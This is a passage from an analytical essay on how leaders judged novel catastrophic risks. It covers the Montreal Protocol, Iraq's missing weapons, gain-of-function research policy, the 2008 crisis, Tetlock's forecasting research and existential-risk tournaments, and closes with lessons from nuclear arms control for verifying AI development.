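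The two superpowers reached opposite decisions about the same technology within about two years. The Soviet Union had more reason to want another weapon because it believed it was behind. Even so, its decision looks much worse on the evidence available at the time. Brezhnev and his colleagues relied on people who stood to gain from the programme, accepted a false picture of their rival, and put their own population at risk for a weapon that could not reach their main enemy. This verdict could change, because the Russian government still keeps the papers from 1971 secret, and most of what we know comes from scientists who weren't present when the decision was made.

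### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed like unusually safe chemicals. They don't burn and are barely toxic, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would release their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields people from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

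The theory was plausible, but the size of the danger was uncertain. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2–4%. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had already restricted CFCs in aerosols, but Britain and France, which had large producers, resisted strong controls. In 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over part of Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. No existing model had predicted this, and scientists had not yet established the cause.

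In September 1987, before scientists had proved that CFCs were depleting the ozone layer, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates deliberately set aside the Antarctic ozone hole because nobody could yet explain it. Some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for about a century, so governments could not have undone the damage quickly if they had waited for proof. The Protocol also committed them to review the science regularly and adjust the limits, which would make it easier to correct limits that were too strict or too loose.

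President Reagan disliked regulation, and some of his officials opposed the treaty to protect the ozone layer. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves from ultraviolet light with hats and sunglasses. But the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted strong controls, and Reagan's own economic advisers concluded that the benefits would far exceed the costs. He approved a firm negotiating position in June 1987. Some people suspect that he was influenced by having had a skin cancer removed from his nose two years earlier, but there is no good evidence for this.

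The economic case for the Montreal Protocol was unusually strong. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports the Environmental Protection Agency's estimates of the treaty's costs and benefits to the United States, with most of the benefits coming from preventing skin cancer.

| American policy | Cost to the United States | Benefit to the United States | Benefit for each dollar spent |
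|---|---|---|---|
| Join the Montreal Protocol | $21 billion | $3,575 billion | $170 |
| Make the same cuts alone | $21 billion | $1,373 billion | $65 |

The United States would have gained by cutting CFCs even if every other country had refused (second row), which is why the ozone problem did not become a race like the one James Miller imagined for AI. The estimates put a high value on preventing deaths far in the future, but acting alone would have been worthwhile even if the benefits had been a tenth as large.

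Industry helped but did not lead. DuPont, the largest producer, had stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 American producers accepted the idea of an international limit, partly because they feared stricter rules at home that would not bind their foreign competitors. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company expected to be able to sell substitutes. It still rejected a complete phase-out in early March 1988, but changed its mind later that month, after an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was already declining over much of the northern hemisphere as well.

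Falling costs can't explain the 1987 decision to restrict CFCs, because most of the savings came later. Once companies knew that restrictions were coming, they had a reason to look for alternatives, and some electronics manufacturers found cheaper ways to clean circuit boards. These savings help explain why governments went further in 1990 and agreed to phase out the main CFCs.

Margaret Thatcher came to the issue later than Reagan. Her government signed the Protocol but had helped to weaken Europe's position in the negotiations, partly to protect the chemical company ICI. In September 1988 she warned about the ozone hole in a speech to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and she called an international conference in London the following March to press for stronger controls. Thatcher had trained as a chemist and took scientific briefings seriously. But by the time she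 spoke out, researchers had tied the Antarctic hole to chlorine from CFCs and the producers' resistance was weakening, so she needed less foresight than the governments that had pushed for controls earlier.

The ozone layer is now recovering, and a 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations projected that it would return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. After a very brief look at the case, MIRI suggested that policy-makers may have dealt with this global risk surprisingly quickly, but noted that people dispute whether they were quick enough. The Protocol came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning, but official estimates of the danger were falling for much of that time, so some of the delay was a reasonable response to the evidence.

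### Iraq's missing weapons

The American government made the opposite mistake in Iraq and went to war over weapons that did not exist. Its fear had a basis, since Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that the country's nuclear programme had been much more advanced than Western intelligence agencies had thought. Saddam Hussein later obstructed the inspectors, who left in 1998. Analysts who had missed one programme were determined not to miss another, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 made political leaders less willing to accept risk.

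The most important physical evidence for a new nuclear programme was Iraq's attempt to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts believed the tubes were for centrifuges, but centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy disagreed. The tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick to make good centrifuges, and they matched the dimensions of a rocket Iraq already produced. The State Department's intelligence bureau sided with the Department of Energy.

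Even if the CIA had been right that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, Iraq's attempt to buy them would have been weak evidence of a nuclear programme, because Iraq needed tubes for rockets anyway. Suppose an observer thought there was a 50% chance that Iraq had a programme, and that Iraq had a 60% chance of trying to buy such tubes if it had a programme and a 50% chance if it did not. The attempt should then have raised the observer's estimate only to about 55% (0.30 / (0.30 + 0.25)).

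American leaders spoke with far more certainty than this. Vice-President Dick Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. The intelligence agencies' formal assessment that October included the dissent about the tubes, but in its main judgements the agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The journalist Murray Waas reported in 2006 that a one-page summary prepared for President George W. Bush also mentioned the dissent. If so, the experts' doubts reached the president, unlike those in Wei Dai's Blu-ray story, and he or his staff gave them too little weight.

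Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002 under the threat of an American attack. They visited hundreds of sites and found no active weapons programme. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets. The invasion began less than two weeks later. American investigators then searched the country and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

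Many opponents of the war also believed that Iraq probably had some banned weapons. Germany's foreign intelligence service estimated in 2001 that Iraq might be able to build a nuclear bomb within about three years. Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, ruled out taking part in a war during his election campaign in the summer of 2002, before the inspectors returned, so we can infer little from his refusal about how he judged the evidence. President Jacques Chirac of France seems to have had real doubts about the weapons. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, recalled that Chirac told him intelligence agencies sometimes "intoxicate each other". But France mainly argued in public that inspections were working and should continue.

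Canada is a better example of a less powerful country that judged the weapons correctly. Alan Barnes, the former intelligence official who co-wrote the study of Canadian analysts' forecasts, reviewed Canada's wartime assessments in *Getting it right* (2020). He found that the analysts saw no sign of a revived nuclear programme and suggested that any chemical weapons were probably left over from before 1991. Canada relied heavily on its allies' intelligence, so better secret information probably doesn't explain its accuracy. Barnes credits experienced analysts, managers who asked for evidence, and a lack of political pressure for a particular answer. He was assessing work by former colleagues, but the documents support his main claim.

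Less powerful governments didn't always judge well either. The British, Spanish, Australian and Polish governments all supported the invasion. In the Netherlands, an official inquiry led by the judge Willibrord Davids concluded in 2010 that the intelligence services had been more cautious than ministers, who repeated the parts of the intelligence reports that suited their policy. Canadian leaders may have judged differently from American leaders because they had not committed themselves to a war and so had less need for the weapons to exist. Power probably contributed to the American error by making that commitment possible, since only the United States could seriously plan to remove Saddam.

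Friedman found that officials are too ready to believe the statements put to them. This fits the Iraq case, but the Bush administration also erred by not waiting for more evidence. Even someone who thought it 80% likely that Iraq had banned weapons could have let the inspectors work for a few more months. Bush and his advisers feared that the troops could not wait in the desert indefinitely and that allied support would fade. But these problems were small compared with a long war that killed more than 4,000 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

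### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two teams of scientists announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The scientists hoped to learn which natural mutations to watch for. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape and start the pandemic the scientists wanted to prevent. Biologists often call such work gain-of-function research, although the term also covers many harmless experiments.

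Expert estimates of the risk differed enormously. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments, replied that with his laboratory's safeguards, an escape that spread among people would be expected less than once in 33 billion years. If a pandemic would kill 10 million people, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure implies 1,000 expected deaths per laboratory per year, while Fouchier's implies about 0.0003.

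Fouchier's figure is hard to believe because it leaves almost no room for unknown mistakes. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was nearly identical to strains from the early 1950s, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories disclosed that they may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, had sent out a sample contaminated with H5N1, and had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room.

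In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It commissioned a study of the risks and benefits and later exempted some projects. The pause was a sensible response to wide disagreement about the experiments, since it did little harm compared with a pandemic and officials could reverse it. The government lifted it in December 2017 and introduced case-by-case reviews. The reviews relied heavily on funding agencies to refer their own projects, and the review panel considered only a handful over the next few years.

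President Trump took a much stricter line in an executive order of May 2025. His White House had by then endorsed the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, although US intelligence agencies were divided and mostly had low confidence in their conclusions. The order defined dangerous research more broadly and promised new restrictions within months. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed by September without a new policy. It also saw signs that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, was still paying for risky work on viruses. The NIH had issued two notices about carrying out the order, including one in June on ending or suspending dangerous projects, as listed in NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

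The White House approved a new policy on high-risk life sciences research on 20 July 2026 and published it eight days later, replacing one that the Biden administration issued in 2024. ASPR, the US health department's emergency preparedness office, summarises the rules in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The federal government will no longer fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research or certain research abroad. Researchers, their institutions and the funding agency must each confirm that a project falls outside the banned categories, and an independent body will review potentially dangerous work.

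To identify dangerous work, officials also now focus on what an experiment might lead to, whereas earlier rules applied to a limited list of pathogens, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven such outcomes, including making an agent spread more easily, helping it to resist treatment and recreating one that has died out. This approach suits new dangers better, because nobody can list a pathogen that doesn't exist yet, but it requires reviewers to predict an experiment's results. The government will also set up a group to monitor advances that combine AI with biology, but it hasn't banned the use of AI in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*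 (2026).

Supporters and critics disagree mainly about what the research is worth. When Trump signed the order, Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the NIH, claimed that such work "does not protect us from pandemics". Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) replied that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. A ban could be justified even if Bhattacharya's sweeping claim is false and the research is useful. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate, each laboratory's research would have to save more than 1,000 lives a year to justify the risk of a pandemic that kills 10 million.

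Bhattacharya (2026) announced the policy in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* and called it the first explicit prohibition of its kind. But withdrawing federal money gives the government much less control over research that companies or other countries pay for. It is also too early to tell whether reviewers will apply the ban narrowly enough to spare the useful vaccine work that the government says it wants to protect.

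### The financial crisis of 2008

The 2008 financial crisis resembles the other cases because powerful people ignored an unlikely disaster, although financial products can't kill millions of people. Jonah Sinick, who investigated the crisis for MIRI, blamed overconfidence and neglect of tail risks, which are improbable but very bad outcomes. His main example was the response to Brooksley Born, a US financial regulator who warned in the late 1990s about risks in poorly regulated markets. Lawrence Summers, then a senior Treasury official, and others dismissed her concerns.

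Sinick also thought that some risks went unaddressed because no agency was responsible for them, so each official could assume that somebody else would deal with them. He called the crisis a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will handle AI well. The challenge is small because financial crises are not new and few people feared for their lives. Some of the bankers who took the risks may also have judged their own interests accurately, since they collected large bonuses.

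### Grading judgement apart from outcome

The table grades each decision separately from its result.

| Decision | Judgement | Outcome | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States gives up biological weapons, 1969 | Good | Mixed: a treaty followed, but the Soviet Union cheated | Broad review and little lost by stopping |
| Soviet Union expands its programme, 1971 | Poor | Bad: a deadly leak and no military use | Interested advisers and a false view of the rival |
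| United States backs ozone controls, 1987 | Good | Good | Acted under uncertainty, with room to adjust |
| Britain resists strong ozone controls until 1988 | Fair | Good | Slow, but corrected as the evidence improved |
| United States invades Iraq, 2003 | Poor | Bad | Ignored dissent and cut short inspections |
| Canada stays out of Iraq, 2003 | Good | Good: avoided the costs of the war | Accurate assessments from shared intelligence |
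| United States pauses pathogen funding, 2014 | Good | Unclear | Cheap, reversible step while experts disagreed |
| United States bans funding for dangerous pathogen research, 2026 | Probably sound | Too early to tell | Strong case for caution, but overstated claims |
| US regulators dismiss financial warnings before 2008 | Poor, on limited evidence | Bad | Overconfidence about unlikely losses |

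Good judgement and good outcomes mostly go together in these cases, but knowing how most of the decisions turned out may sway anyone grading them, as it swayed Baron and Hershey's subjects. The Iraq grade should still hold, because the Department of Energy's experts had explained the problem with the tubes before the war. The ozone grade is less secure. If the Antarctic hole had turned out to have a natural cause, more people would remember the Protocol as an expensive overreaction, although the decision would have been just as reasonable.

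The choice of cases could also tilt the results in either direction. We know far more about Iraq and the Soviet programme than about dangers that officials quietly dealt with. The United States accounts for six of the nine rows, mostly because its records are more open, so the table is a poor guide to whether powerful states do better than weak ones. Even a few different cases could change the impression. MIRI suggested studying the early rules for recombinant DNA, which might improve the record because scientists paused some experiments in 1974 until they had agreed on precautions. Leaded petrol would make the record look worse. Doctors warned in the 1920s that it could slowly poison the public, but a committee appointed by the US surgeon general found no good reason to ban it, and American drivers kept using it for decades.

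## Does expertise in one kind of risk carry over to another?

Leó Szilárd foresaw the atomic bomb before other physicists took it seriously, but he overestimated how close Germany was to building one. Ronald Reagan came to understand Soviet fears but misjudged missile defence. People can judge one danger well and a closely related one badly. This is awkward for a leader facing a new danger, because the available advisers earned their reputations on older ones. A president worried about an unfamiliar technology might consult a nuclear strategist, an epidemiologist or a former head of intelligence. Their advice is worth more than other people's only if skill gained in one field helps them judge well in another, which is called transfer of expertise.

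Skill can be narrow. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a 1973 experiment in which chess masters glanced at a board and then recalled where the pieces were. They recalled positions from real games much better than novices did, but did no better when the pieces were placed at random. Years of play had taught them to recognise familiar patterns but had not improved their memory in general.

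### When does experience produce good intuition?

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to establish when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

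Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, because they had watched many babies and soon found out which ones fell ill. Stock pickers fail the first condition, since share prices already reflect any public information that could predict them. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in the same category.

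A novel catastrophic risk fails the second condition by definition, because nobody has had any practice with it. Whether it fails the first depends on the danger. The table shows roughly how well several tasks meet the two conditions.

| Task | Reliable cues? | Practice with quick feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting house fires | Yes | Yes |
| Forecasting tomorrow's rain | Yes | Yes, every day |
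| Managing a nuclear crisis | Some | Very little |
| Containing a new virus | Some, because biology limits what it can do | None until it spreads |
| Controlling AI more capable than people | Unknown | None for catastrophic failures |

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and tested his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues. His hunches kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself. A leader who has stood firm in three nuclear crises and survived them all may also have learned the wrong lesson and be just as sure of it.

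Even real experts are usually expert in only part of their job, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good at checking accounts and poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. An epidemiologist may likewise know how fast a disease spreads but have no special skill at predicting how long people will obey a lockdown. Experts and observers both struggle to see where the skill stops, and the experts' confidence is a poor guide. But Klein observed that engineers and weather forecasters tend to refuse questions outside their competence, and he regards the ability to notice that a situation is unfamiliar as part of true expertise. An experienced adviser may therefore help a president just by recognising that the usual rules no longer apply.

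The two conditions concern intuition, and careful analysis can sometimes succeed without practice. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, though nobody had ever seen such an explosion. Nine years later, many people with the same training expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, and the fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Knowledge of physics carried over to a new weapon in both cases, but only to the extent that the physicists had considered every factor that mattered.

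### Experts inside and outside their own fields

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political experts in a study that lasted about twenty years and became the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, explain that he recruited 284 people who commented or gave advice on political and economic trends for a living. He asked them to estimate the probabilities of events inside and outside their fields. Questions typically offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock had collected 82,361 forecasts by 2003. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, put the total at about 28,000, probably because they count the three probabilities for each question as one prediction.

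The experts in Tetlock's study barely beat a strategy of giving every outcome an equal chance, and they did worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that they were no more accurate in their own fields than outside them, although expertise made them more confident.

That result has two possible explanations. Expertise might carry over so well that a specialist on Russia can forecast South African politics just as accurately, or it might add so little that there is nothing to carry over. Tetlock's other comparisons suggest a mixture. A group of Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts, so education and general knowledge of the world seem to help with most political questions. But Gardner and Tetlock say that further knowledge stops helping surprisingly early, at about the level of an attentive reader of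 a good newspaper, and that doctorates and professorships add almost nothing beyond that.

Access to classified information made no significant difference to forecasting accuracy either, according to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*. This weakens the argument that the powerful judge new dangers better because they are better informed, at least for broad political forecasts. The finding does not apply to a secret that settles the question, such as the number of Soviet warheads in Cuba.

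The experts' way of thinking mattered more than their credentials. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and doubt all of them a little. Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs. They also did better in their own fields than outside them, while hedgehogs did worse in their own. Combining the two groups may have hidden both effects. Tetlock told WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that more knowledge makes hedgehogs' long-term predictions worse, because they use it selectively to justify more extreme conclusions.

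Foxes also learned more from surprises. Collins reports that when events went against them, they revised their beliefs 59% as much as they should have, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. Suppose an expert gives a theory a 70% chance of being right, and new evidence should reduce that to 40%. A typical fox would end up at about 52% and a typical hedgehog at about 64%. With a new danger, most of the evidence arrives after the adviser has formed an opinion, so this difference could matter more than what the adviser knew at the start.

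Some experts defended their bad forecasts as "the right mistake", since it was better to overestimate a threat than to miss it. The defence is reasonable in principle, and Ford could have used it to defend his response to swine flu. But when Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for it, the hedgehogs still did worse.

The study has limits as a test of expertise. Collins notes that Tetlock chose hard questions with sensible answers to pick from, which makes guessing look better, and that busy respondents may not have thought very hard. The questions were also about politics and economics. A virologist can use biology to forecast whether a virus can infect ferrets, but a political scientist has no comparable regularity to use in forecasting when a regime will fall.

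Tetlock also found a weakness in foxes that matters to governments, which often prepare for new dangers by imagining scenarios. He asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, and then asked about a series of detailed scenarios in which it did or did not. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but each scenario seemed plausible once the experts had thought about it, and the totals averaged 158% overall and 209% among foxes.

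Kahneman and Klein recommend a related exercise, the premortem, in which team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and each spend two minutes writing down why. Collins suspects that premortems could have the same harmful effect on some forecasters. A leader can reduce that risk by using the exercise to find flaws in a plan and estimating their probabilities separately afterwards.

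### Habits that do carry over

Tetlock became more optimistic after he and his colleagues ran the Good Judgment Project, which entered a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community in 2011. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said the results suggested it was possible to find and develop talent in ways his earlier work had missed. The project won every year. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues credit its success to identifying talented people, training them, having them work in teams, putting the best of them together in elite teams, and combining everyone's forecasts with new algorithms. Members of the elite teams became known as superforecasters. Most were generalists with no professional background in the subjects they forecast.

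The evidence for training is particularly good because the researchers assigned people to it at random. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that a course lasting less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments. A score of 0.200 would improve to between 0.178 and 0.188. The gain is modest, but it lasted much longer than the effect of Friedman's two-minute warning to security officials has been shown to last, and it helped people with questions they had not seen during the training.

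Effort also mattered. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, the more accurate forecasters spent longer on each question, revised their forecasts more often, and treated forecasting as a skill that needed practice and constant attention to the news. Few heads of government could work like that, though their staff could.

Political knowledge still helped, and the skill carried over only from one geopolitical question to another. The questions had clear answers, usually within a year, so forecasters received the regular feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary. The project could not show whether the same people would be good at estimating the chance of a catastrophe in 2100.

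### Specialists and superforecasters on catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 (*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*). It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to see what each group could teach the other. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology, as well as people who study extinction risks in general. Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams, and tried to persuade one another. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time to reward accuracy, so some prizes went to the people who best predicted what other participants would say.

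The main questions were about the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2100. A catastrophe was an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives the median forecasts. For each named cause, the expert figures come from specialists in that risk.

| Cause | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
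|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

Experts on other risks were generally less worried about AI than the AI specialists, but more worried than the superforecasters. The specialists may know things that others don't. They may also be self-selected, since someone who thinks AI is harmless is unlikely to make a career of studying its dangers. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long regarded AI as a grave threat.

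Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that months of discussion did not bring the experts and superforecasters closer together in most categories of risk, as the organisers had hoped it would. Their estimates were closest on nuclear catastrophe, where both groups could draw on the same long history of crises and accidents, and the experts' estimate was twice the superforecasters'. On extinction by an engineered pathogen, which has never happened, the experts' estimate was 100 times higher.

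A leader may not need to know which group is right. A catastrophe, as the tournament defined it, would kill at least 800 million people today, so the superforecasters' 2.1% chance of an AI catastrophe implies at least about 17 million expected deaths, and the specialists' 12% implies at least 96 million. Either figure would justify many inexpensive precautions. The disagreement matters more for drastic measures, such as stopping a useful technology altogether.

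### Does a good short-term record help?

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the third percentile of participants. But individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

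Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to the results AI systems later achieved on three tests, and to an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
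| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results are closely connected, because language models improved faster than almost everyone expected and this affected every row. The evidence is therefore closer to one question on which the specialists did about two and a half times better than the superforecasters. If the results were four separate tests of judgement, they would be very strong evidence for the specialists, because multiplying the probabilities in each column makes this combination of results about 65 times as likely on the specialists' forecasts as on the superforecasters'.

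The specialists' advantage looks even smaller when the questions on climate technology are included, because specialists made larger errors than superforecasters on those. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Specialists in both fields expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. The AI specialists may have done better because they knew more about AI, or only because specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology they study.

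The institute also found that people with better short-term records did not hold different views about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants included people with very different opinions about extinction. With 169 people, a correlation would have to be larger than about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance, so the test could have missed a weak relationship. It could also have missed a stronger one, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely and the participants were all already fairly good forecasters. More questions will be ready for scoring in 2030.

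For now, a president can't learn the risk from a new technology by asking whoever has the best forecasting record. But a record as bad as the public sample's does justify ignoring someone's forecast. Combining opinions is also probably better than choosing among them, since the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

### Biologists who had to forecast AI

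Some new risks span two fields, so specialists in one may lack expertise in the other. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about one such risk, that AI could help somebody start an epidemic. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems could match a team of leading virologists at solving practical laboratory problems. Superforecasters expected a smaller increase. The experts thought that safeguards on AI models, together with compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, could bring the risk down to about 0.4%.

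Most of the experts didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. Tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, indicated that a model released in April 2025, a few months after the experts answered, had already done so. Someone who accepted their whole forecast would have thought the risk would stay at 0.3% for years, but their estimate of the risk if AI matched the virologists implied that it had already risen fivefold. The experts' field covered how much a skilled assistant could help an attacker but not how soon such an assistant would exist, so a minister could have used their judgement on the first question and asked someone else about the second.

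AI specialists might not have been much better at the timing. The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters about AI, and concluded in 2026 that recent test results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. In that spring's survey, assuming AI outperforms nearly all professionals at mental work sometime this century, the median expert expected this by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. It is too early to check either forecast. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had been much more sceptical than the specialists that such AI would come soon, so some of them seem to have changed their views considerably.

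### Trespassing on other people's subjects

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne argues that experts should be much more modest when they judge questions outside their field. A trespasser may lack the other field's evidence, the skills needed to interpret it, or both. Lacking the skills is more dangerous, because people who lack them often can't tell. A physicist who reads some papers on vaccines will understand the words but may never learn which studies specialists rejected years ago.

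Ballantyne says trespassers might defend themselves by claiming that the other field has no relevant evidence, that their own evidence settles the question, or that their skills transfer. He accepts that any of these may sometimes be true, but thinks trespassers seldom have good reason to believe it. Tetlock's results support this view, since expertise raised confidence more reliably than accuracy.

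The pandemic provided an example of the kind Ballantyne's article describes. In March 2020 Richard Epstein, an American law professor, estimated in an article that COVID-19 would kill about 500 people in the United States. He soon raised the estimate to 5,000. The article reportedly circulated among officials in the Trump administration. The disease has since killed more than a million Americans.

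But critics of Ballantyne's advice can reply that a new problem has no established experts, so if everyone waits for a qualified person to speak, nobody will. Early work on a new danger has to come from people trained in something else. Szilárd, for example, had no qualifications in nuclear arms control in 1939 because the field didn't exist yet.

Experts on a risk may not know every field it involves. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that the COVID-19 virus was not airborne. Physicists and engineers who study how particles move through air disagreed, and that July 239 scientists publicly supported an appeal to take airborne spread seriously. They were right, and health authorities later accepted that the virus travels through the air. Their expertise was relevant because how long a droplet stays in the air is a question about physics, which they knew better than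 many of the infection specialists did.

The difference between Epstein and the aerosol scientists suggests judging advisers less by their profession than by whether they can name the part of the problem their knowledge covers and explain why it still holds there. The scientists could do this, but Epstein's legal training gave him no such link to the spread of a virus. A problem without settled experts usually has familiar parts, and Ballantyne's advice to be modest still applies to the rest.

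### What can nuclear arms control teach about AI?

Nuclear arms control is a useful test case because its specialists often give advice on AI. They have spent decades on three practical problems that could arise again with AI: checking whether a rival is keeping a promise, preventing misunderstandings in a crisis, and learning from accidents.

The method of verification carries over well. An inspector asks what a cheat would have to do, which of those steps somebody could observe, and how much warning that would give. To make a uranium bomb, a state needs roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235 and a plant to enrich uranium. Under the missile treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987, American inspectors could wait at the gates of a Soviet missile factory and check what came out. Training the most advanced AI also requires things that are hard to hide, such as tens of thousands of specialised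 chips and enough electricity for a town. A specialist in verification would know to track the chips from the factory and to have states agree on inspection rules before anyone needs them.

Nuclear arms control's limits on quantities don't carry over to AI. Physics fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, but better software reduces how much computing a given AI system needs. If the requirement halved every year, a cheat could build the same system five years later with one thirty-second of the chips, and a limit that was safe when negotiators wrote it would soon let almost everything through. Counting fails too, because a warhead can be in only one place, whereas a trained AI model is a file that somebody can copy in hours. Destroying one copy in front of inspectors doesn't prove that the others are gone.

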